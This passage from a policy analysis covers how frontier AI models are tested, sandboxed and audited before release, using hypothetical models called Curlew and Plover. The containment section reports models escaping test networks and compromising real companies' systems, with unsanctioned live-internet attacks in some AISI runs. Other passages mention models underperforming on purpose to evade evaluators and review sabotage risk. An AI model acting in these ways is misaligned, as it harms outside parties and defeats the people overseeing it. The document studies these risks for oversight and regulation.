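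AI Airlock led to recommendations for new guidance, including on which software changes a manufacturer could agree in advance with its assessor. It approved no products. An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants were satisfied but wanted the programme to produce clearer regulatory guidance. The programme's technical experts thought that testing should last six to 12 months.

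Singapore has used a sandbox to develop the AI testing industry. In early 2025, a government-backed pilot paired 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot did not relax any laws or approve any products. Its results, published that May, were mostly practical advice, such as that companies should not expect to find suitable test data ready-made. A permanent assurance sandbox followed in July.

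Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, unlike the EU's sandboxes, can agree to relax state rules for a company. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic illnesses. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works without them. This review would expose a common error quickly, but it would probably miss an error that occurs once in a thousand renewals.

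### Funding and survival are poor measures of safety

The best-known evidence that sandboxes work comes from finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, opened one in 2016. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms that entered it then raised about 15 percent more capital than firms that did not. The entrants' probability of raising capital rose by 50 percent, and they were more likely to survive.

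These are good results for a policy meant to help new companies. They provide little evidence about whether customers are safer, because investors care mainly about what a firm will earn. A lender that misleads its borrowers can attract capital and stay in business for years. To study safety, researchers would have to compare complaints, customers' losses and enforcement actions between sandbox firms and similar firms outside. For AI, they would also have to count harm to people who never used the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

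### From one application to a general-purpose model

The EU's AI sandboxes are for AI systems, meaning products such as Tern's tool, not the general-purpose models inside them. The closest fit for a frontier developer comes from the 2026 amendments, which allow the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for, among others, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Marlow could apply to bring in the chat version of Curlew. However, the AI Office does not have to create this sandbox, and small and medium-sized firms would have priority. Large developers have also not been typical sandbox users. For example, large enterprises submitted only 8 percent of applications to the second phase of AI Airlock.

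If a regulator did admit Curlew, the best argument for relying on the trial would be that access could be staged. Marlow might start with the 5,000 customers of one bank, then expand to 100,000 people and later to a million. Before each expansion, the regulator would read the incident reports and decide whether to continue. Small trials are good at finding common failures. If 39 percent of a product's outputs go beyond its purpose, a random sample of ten will almost certainly include one that does. A trial can also show what people use Curlew for, and whether Marlow's staff notice abuse and can withdraw a faulty update. The regulator would learn all this while it could still keep the product from millions of other people.

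A rare harm, such as a failure that affects one user in a million, would probably not appear in a trial with 5,000 customers, or even 100,000. Expanding the trial would eventually reveal it, but a trial with several million users is hard to distinguish from a release. Marlow could not cancel the later stages if it had published the model's files at the start.

Users in a sandbox trial also differ from those a model will have after release. Bank customers who agree to be monitored are unlikely to include someone planning a biological attack. The TORTUS result shows how this could mislead a regulator. A safeguard against manipulation made no measurable difference when nobody was attempting manipulation. A trial among cooperative users could therefore make such a safeguard look unnecessary, even though some people will certainly attempt manipulation once a model has hundreds of millions of users.

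People's habits may also change after the trial. Participants in AI Airlock's workshops expected clinicians to check a reliable system's work less carefully over time. If the participants are right, a six-month trial could end while clinicians are still unusually alert, and mistakes like the ones they caught during the trial would later get through.

These objections are reasons to run longer trials with more varied users when testing for ordinary faults. They are nearly decisive against relying on a sandbox to test for catastrophic misuse, because the regulator needs evidence from skilled people who are trying to cause harm. Government laboratories can supply some of that evidence by attacking the model before release. A sandbox could still test part of the defence if the regulator placed its own attackers among the customers without telling the staff who monitor for abuse.

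If Curlew completed six months at the bank without a serious incident, the regulator could reasonably let Marlow offer the same filtered chat product to more of the bank's customers. That result would not justify letting Marlow open the programming interface, because other companies could use it to build products that none of the 5,000 customers had tried.

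## Government testing of unreleased models

Government laboratories try to find out before release what a skilled attacker could do with a model like Curlew, which six months of testing with a bank's cooperative customers would not reveal. The best known are CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither can refuse a release. By late October 2026, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Most writing about its work uses the old name.

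### From agreement to report

The US government tests unreleased models under agreements with developers, who are not required to hand them over. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had renegotiated the first two agreements. The 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for publishing the results.

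The developer and the government must also agree on which version of the model to test. Results from a nearly finished model are more relevant, since late training can add abilities or weaken refusals, but testing this late leaves the developer less time to fix problems. US officials have encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. A developer could reduce the problem by submitting an early version for the long tests and the final version for a short retest.

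The kind of access testers have matters as much as the version of the model they test. Testers who use the ordinary programming interface, with every filter running, see what a customer would see. This works well for testing safeguards but poorly for measuring ability, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. To measure ability, testers need a copy without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol in configurations that customers could not buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

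Testers who have the model's weights can also retrain it to remove its refusals, study its internal workings and ask it classified questions on computers that the developer cannot observe. However, anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

Before setting tasks, testers need a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and with what skills. For example, a student with no laboratory training might benefit from an explanation that a state weapons programme would find useless. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

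Automated tasks are the cheapest part of testing to repeat. The company Scale AI worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got roughly 67 percent right. When models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they usually still answered it.

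A model can answer such questions accurately yet provide little uplift, the help it gives beyond what its user already knows. A novice with a search engine might do almost as well. To measure uplift directly, testers would have to give the same task to novices with and without the model.

Specialists can also attack the model by hand. A chemist can follow up on a partly useful answer and judge whether its mistakes would be easy to correct, which is not possible with a fixed list of questions. Other specialists look for ways around the safeguards.

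The testers then compare the results with those of earlier models, whose effects are partly known. If Curlew correctly answers 60 of 100 hazardous questions and a model that has been on sale for a year answers 58, releasing Curlew probably adds little danger. If the older model answers 20, the case for delay is much stronger. Because ten models in a row could each look only slightly more dangerous than the last, the testers also need a fixed point of comparison, such as what a trained specialist can do.

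Finally, the developer receives the findings and can act on them before release. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements as a result of CAISI's work with AISI.

### A published test: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how well the model could carry out cyberattacks in two kinds of test.

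One test was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level challenges. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025.

The other, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

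The three successes show that the model can carry out such an attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If a later model succeeded five times out of ten, chance could easily explain the difference. A model that fails most of the time could still be useful to an attacker, who can try again. At a true rate of 30 percent, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83 percent of the time.

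Counting the steps a model completes gives officials an earlier warning than counting complete attacks. Opus 4.6 got halfway through on average but never completed an attack, so it would have looked harmless on a pass-or-fail measure.

A regulator would need more information before concluding that Mythos Preview endangered real companies. A simulated company whose staff never respond is easier to attack than one with an alert security team. The regulator would also have to consider the safeguards around the released product, as with Plover.

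AISI has had trouble keeping its forecasts current. It tracks the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. Over a year, task length grows almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. A newer version of Mythos has since completed all of AISI's attack simulations, so the institute will need harder ones to measure how much better the next model is.

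### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the security agencies a larger part in US testing. It assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult NIST, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

The agencies had 60 days to create two things. One was a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber abilities and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order does not ask for equivalent benchmarks for biological or chemical weapons.

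The other was a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who are given the model so they can strengthen their defences. Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although press reports often describe them as running until public release, which comes later.

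The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, pushed for this language and helped keep the framework voluntary. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government has no veto and developers decide when to release their models. Developers would still have to negotiate how officials handle model weights and trade secrets.

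The clause limits what officials can establish under that section of the order, but it leaves their powers under other laws intact. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they returned. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A developer deciding whether to volunteer for a test would have had both cases in mind.

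### How the summer's framework works

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds are. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people familiar with a White House meeting for companies on 4 August.

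According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Reviewers from several parts of the administration would examine a model during the 30 days. The model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to resemble the government's existing evaluations.

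Excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, is hard to justify on safety grounds. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can remove their safeguards, so testing before release matters more for them than for closed models. The government could hardly expect Chinese developers to volunteer their models, though it can download and test them once they are published. But if an American company planned an open release, officials could examine its model while there was still time to change it.

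It is also unclear what a developer must do about a bad test result. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* lists this among the missing details, along with what the developer's business customers would learn. The order does not require developers to fix a problem or delay a release.

Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. It argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies can release products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government first handed over 132 pages, which disclosed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). It then declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to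 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The reported instruction to CAISI

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings about frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House's science director, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*).

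The senator's letter cites the Journal and offers no other evidence, so the claim depends on one newspaper's unnamed sources. It is plausible, because the executive order had just given classified testing to other agencies. Scale published DualChem in October, so its publication does not show whether the claim is true.

If the report is right, the public lost something useful, though perhaps less than it seems. Budd's examples of CAISI's published work are evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic never guaranteed public results for American models.

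### What secrecy does to the evidence

Classified tests can be more realistic than public ones. NSA staff could ask a model to attack the kind of system that a foreign intelligence service is targeting, information that a public test must not reveal. Keeping questions secret also protects unclassified tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and that DualChem's creators therefore withheld its data. Otherwise, a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers.

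The drawback of a classified test is that outsiders cannot find the testers' mistakes. Suppose that officials set a limit of 65 correct answers out of 100, and Plover scores 68. If the answer key is wrong on five questions and Plover gave the same wrong answers, its true score is 63. Any chemist could report those errors if the test were public, but with a classified test, Marlow might never learn which questions Plover had answered, let alone that the key was wrong. Errors that make a score too low are more dangerous, and a developer whose model has passed has no reason to look for them.

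A developer also needs some detail to fix its model. If the NSA told Marlow only that Plover exceeded the threshold, Marlow's engineers would not know which safeguard to improve. Under the order, the agencies should share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which Budd reads as leaving that judgement to the NSA's director.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders cannot learn from a hidden process. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

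Most of these problems come from hiding the rules, which does little for security. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which models the framework covers, how a developer can dispute a result or what follows a failure. Officials do have good reason to protect the test questions and the threat information behind them. AISI's account of Mythos Preview gives the number of steps, attempts and successes without telling a reader how to attack anything. A US agency could publish the same kind of detail and let a second government laboratory with the necessary clearances repeat the full test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

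### Keeping the model inside the test

Removing a model's safeguards and asking it to attack a computer is itself dangerous. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that such tests had gone wrong. An OpenAI agent escaped a restricted test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three companies during cyber tests. Meta then became the third major developer to report such a breach, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

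In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 cyber tests on seven models and found that in 10 of the tests the model acted outside its instructions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took most of the 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to tamper with a real open-source software project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) notes that the conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off. AISI urged caution in interpreting the results.

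Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 percent. That figure is alarming for the design of tests, because a laboratory that runs a thousand tests under the same conditions could expect about 80 with unsanctioned actions and would have to notice each one in time to stop it. It isn't the rate to expect from the products that customers use.

AISI had a reason to allow internet access, since real attackers have it and a model without it may do worse in a test than it would in their hands. But testers can supply much of what the model needs inside an isolated network, including copies of public websites and imitation companies. This may make the results somewhat less realistic, which is acceptable when the alternative is to risk harming people who never agreed to take part. Simulations can also show whether a model is inclined to exceed its instructions. In September, AISI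 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models had.

Containment also depends on how soon someone notices an escape. If staff take an hour to notice that a model has left its test network, a switch that stops it instantly is of little use. A regulator should therefore ask how quickly a laboratory detects escapes, and could check by staging a harmless escape without warning.

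The June executive order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against disloyal insiders while the government has a developer's model. These conditions guard against theft and misuse of the model, but the order does not require safeguards for outsiders whom the model could harm. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company harmed by a government test would have to rely on another law.

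An approval law could fill this gap by applying the same containment rules to developers, private evaluators and government laboratories. Before receiving a model without safeguards, a laboratory would have to show that the test network has no unintended route to the internet and that someone who can stop the run is watching it. It would also have to report any escape to the people affected. AISI published an incident report, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Under such a law, the institute would have to finish the essential changes before testing the next model.

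## What a third-party audit examines

Government testers learn a lot about a model like Plover, but much less about Marlow, the company that would run it. An outside auditor can examine both. People use the word "audit" for several different jobs, so a regulator deciding on a release needs to know which one the auditor did.

### Compliance, risk and claims

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will test for serious dangers and limit them. If Marlow promises in its framework to run a biological test before every release, the auditor looks for records of those tests. In a model risk assessment, the auditor judges how dangerous a model is with its safeguards on. The auditor who staged 60 attacks on Plover was doing this kind of assessment. In claim verification, the auditor checks only whether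 a single statement is true, such as Marlow's figure for the computing power it used in training.

A model risk assessment can support a decision on one release if the auditor examined the version that the developer plans to release. Claim verification can support the decision when the decision depends on the claim. The regulator kept Curlew's programming interface closed because an auditor had found that the filters did not cover it. A correct training figure would help less, because the regulator could use it to determine whether a law applies to Plover, but not whether Plover would assist an attacker.

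An annual compliance audit cannot support the decision to release a model alone. Suppose an auditor reports in March that Marlow followed its framework all year. Marlow finishes training Plover in July and wants to release it in September, so the auditor has never seen the model. Even a report finished the day before release could mislead, because the framework may be weak. If the framework allowed the release of any model that succeeded in fewer than half of its simulated attacks, Plover, with 4 successes in 20, would comply.

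The regulator can still use the March report to decide how far to trust Marlow's next application. If Marlow skipped two promised tests last year, officials have good reason to ask for the raw results this time.

### How far an audit could reach

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed design for third-party audits. Auditors would have access to non-public information, which they would use to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to assess its models and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

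The proposal covers companies whose models are at most a year behind the best available, and it concentrates on models whose weights the developer keeps private. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as permanently deleting important files
- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harm that develops between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

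Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm. This is some reassurance that the list covers familiar failures, but a database of past incidents cannot include kinds of disaster that have not happened yet.

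According to the same paper, California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave out the emotional and social harms entirely, and the EU's code of practice includes them only in part. A developer could therefore pass an audit against either state's law even if its chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to hurt themselves.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit provides stronger evidence when the auditor takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a quick review from a deep one.

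| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
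| AAL-3 | The auditor checks more of the company's claims directly | Risks across the company, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible; leading companies should pilot it |
| AAL-4 | The auditor checks enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible; pilots should follow those for AAL-3 |

Brundage and colleagues call even AAL-1 the peak of current practice. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Higher levels cost more and take longer, which is a reason to ask for AAL-2 first from the companies whose models could do the most damage.

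At the levels they can reach today, auditors are better at catching mistakes than lies. An AAL-2 auditor would probably notice if Marlow's staff forgot to connect the filters to the programming interface, but might not notice if they built a false set of logs. Financial auditors face this problem too. The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise less than that.

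An approval regulator would therefore need other defences against deception. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would prohibit materially misleading statements about required evaluations and protect employees who report serious risks. An engineer who knew about the false logs could then tell officials what the auditor had missed.

### What an auditor needs to see

Like a government tester, an auditor with access only to the public interface can test the model's safeguards but not its full ability. The auditor also cannot assess a stronger model that Marlow has not released.

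An unfiltered copy of the model or access to its weights would let the auditor judge the model's full ability. An auditor who reads the model's written reasoning may also catch it underperforming on purpose. Brundage and colleagues think such underperformance will become more likely as models improve.

An auditor can use the training records to establish whether Marlow crossed a legal threshold for computing power. The records may also show that the training data included the test questions. If so, the auditor should discount the scores, however carefully the testers ran the test.

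Some of the most dangerous uses of a model may never involve a customer. Marlow could let its engineers use Plover without filters for months before a release, or keep the model in-house permanently. An auditor who examines only the product on sale cannot tell whether an employee could steal the weights or whether Plover might damage Marlow's own systems. To judge either risk, the auditor has to see where Plover runs inside the company, what it can connect to and who may use it.

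Logs are evidence of how safeguards perform on ordinary days. Marlow's account team caught 57 of the 60 staged attacks, but the auditor may have visited in a week when the whole team was at work. With six months of logs, the auditor could compare weekdays with public holidays and measure how long staff took to act on each alert.

Internal documents and staff interviews can reveal pressure on a safety team to narrow a test or approve a release early. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident. No test of the model would have uncovered those concerns, but an auditor who spoke to the staff or read their emails might have. Interviews alone are weaker evidence, because people misremember and may fear for their jobs, so the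 auditor should look for documents that support what staff say.

Companies have good reasons to guard much of this material. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. That seems riskier, since the auditor could not easily tell what the summary left out.

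Whatever the arrangement, the audit report has to state what the auditor was able to examine, because "We found no serious weakness" could follow two weeks of testing through the public interface or six months of work inside the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if an audit leaves out major risks, customers may mistake its limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the warning applies to regulators too.

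### Reviews that have taken place

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits, a level at which the auditor depends heavily on what the company tells it. Such a review is a useful check on a company's reasoning, but weaker evidence about facts that only the company can observe.

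CAISI's joint work with the UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a review that led to changes, as OpenAI and Anthropic improved their security afterward. Brundage and colleagues report that collaborations with government institutes have tested deeper access than most private evaluators get, including access to models' written reasoning and to internal documents. A private auditor with the same access could presumably do similar work.

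Outsiders usually can't tell what access a private reviewer had, what the review found and what the developer corrected as a result. Developers tend to agree the terms in confidential contracts and can influence when a review takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. The documents that accompany new models often leave out the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names.

### Anthropic's proposal for published reviews

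Under Anthropic's framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and the use of AI to speed up dangerous research. An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted report, the documents describing each new model and access to the developer's most capable models. The developer would also have to give reasonable answers to relevant questions.

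The evaluator would then publish a review covering any disagreement with the company's main claims, whether the risk report contained enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous, and whether the company had good grounds for its redactions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review.

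After reading both versions of the report, the evaluator could say whether Marlow had redacted instructions for an attack or only an embarrassing test result.

The proposal is less specific about evidence from inside the company. It does not expressly entitle the evaluator to logs, training records or interviews, so Marlow might answer a question about its account team without producing records. The evaluator could complain about this in the review, and a government agency could treat inadequate access as a violation.

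The review may also be published too late to inform a release decision. If Marlow published its risk report in January and released Plover in March, the next report might not appear until July, so the evaluator's published verdict on Plover could come after four months of public use.

### The Illinois audit law

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally capable model would have to publish some information about it but would not need an auditor.

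The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins in January 2028, so the first auditors may have little history of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine, although California already has similar rules.

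Lawyers differ on what the audit covers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, says that the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations, which would include reporting a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describe an audit limited to the requirements for safety frameworks. The narrower reading looks more likely, because DLA Piper ties the statute's wording to one section. Under that reading, an auditor could give a favourable report to a company that had failed to report an incident.

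The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each material deviation and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff are in charge of the framework and have enough authority. It must describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. DLA Piper notes that the Act does not define "internal controls", so one auditor might test the safeguards while another reviews the organisation chart.

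Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

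DLA Piper notes that no state body has an express right to see the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. But officials would first need a reason to sue, and that reason could be in a passage the developer had redacted. An approval regulator, by contrast, would have to receive the full report before making its decision.

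The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company required to have an audit, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Publishing a bad report may cost a company more than the fine if customers read it.

The Act does not require an audit before a developer releases a model. A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before deployment. An auditor could find that the developer had skipped that review, but by then people might have been using the model for most of a year.

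### The White House accord

The companies that will need auditors in Illinois may hire them much sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

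1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

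The accord is voluntary, and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether the four steps will later become law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's safety is a broader job than assessing a company's controls, and it is unclear from the statement which the auditors will do. An auditor could check that Marlow has a procedure for investigating alerts without finding out whether Plover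 can evade it.

The audit criteria are also unsettled. The companies will write the minimum internal standards for their controls themselves, and they have until 31 January 2027 to put them in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An auditor who starts in December might therefore have no agreed standard to apply. Desai points out that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor.

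Each company will aim to have its independent board committee meet by the same January date to review its compliance with the accord. The auditor may have little to report to the committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore release several models before its auditor reported on any of them, without breaking any promise it made in December.

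## Who may act as an auditor, and who chooses and pays them

The White House accord lets each company hire whichever auditor it likes. Most AI evaluation already works this way. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) describes evaluators as auditing systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Before relying on their reports, an approval regulator would need to know whether the evaluators could find a serious fault and were free to report it. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, and California enacted two laws on the subject.

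### Competence, threat knowledge and security

An auditor of a frontier developer has to understand both AI models and auditing, and few firms do. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no audit experience. It suggests that cybersecurity auditors might learn AI safety before the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

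Qualifications and past clients are weak evidence of competence in such a new field. A regulator could test applicants directly by giving them a system with known faults. Officials might plant ten weaknesses in the filters and records of an old version of Curlew and give each applicant four weeks to find them. A firm that found eight would have shown more competence than one that sent a long list of publications. Officials would need new faults for each round, because later applicants would hear about the old ones.

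Auditors need to understand the threat as well as how to test a model. A software engineer can measure how often Plover refuses a dangerous request, but probably can't tell whether its instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Officials could ask the applicant's biologists to grade 50 AI answers that government scientists had already graded, then compare the marks. A firm might do well in cybersecurity and badly in biology, so its accreditation should name the subjects it may audit. Where grading requires classified knowledge, the firm would need staff with security clearances or would have to leave that part to a government laboratory.

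Auditors who hold an unfiltered copy of a model also become a target for thieves. Anthropic would require evaluators with this kind of access to match their security to the damage a theft could cause. A regulator could check this by hiring specialists to try to steal a harmless decoy file from the auditor's network. Small research groups, including some of the best at finding faults, might fail this test. They could still take part by working at a secure site that someone else runs.

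Illinois lets the developer impose its own security rules on the auditor, including review on the developer's premises and limits on taking notes or copying documents. These rules protect secrets, but they also let the audited company decide how much evidence the auditor can keep, so standard terms from the regulator would be safer.

### Financial ties and legal responsibility

Shares in the developer are the most obvious financial tie, but an auditor might also sell it advice, receive free computing power from it or hope for a job there. Anthropic suggests that evaluators certify their independence and disclose their funding, pay, shareholdings, board seats and employment. Officials could compare these statements with company accounts and share registers. They should also ask how much of the auditor's income comes from one client, because an auditor that earns 70 percent of its fees from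 one developer has a strong reason to keep that developer happy, even if it owns no shares in it.

Someone must also be answerable for the report. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign it, which identifies that person but doesn't penalize carelessness. The civil penalties in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* apply to developers, not auditors. A regulator could check an applicant's legal responsibility by reading its insurance policy and its contract with the developer. If the contract limits the auditor's liability to the fee, an expensive mistake would cost the auditor very little.

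### What the written rules require

The main laws and proposals broadly agree that auditors should be competent and independent. They differ more on who checks that auditors are. California's rules come from the registration law described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act.

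| Rules | Competence | Independence | Who chooses the auditor |
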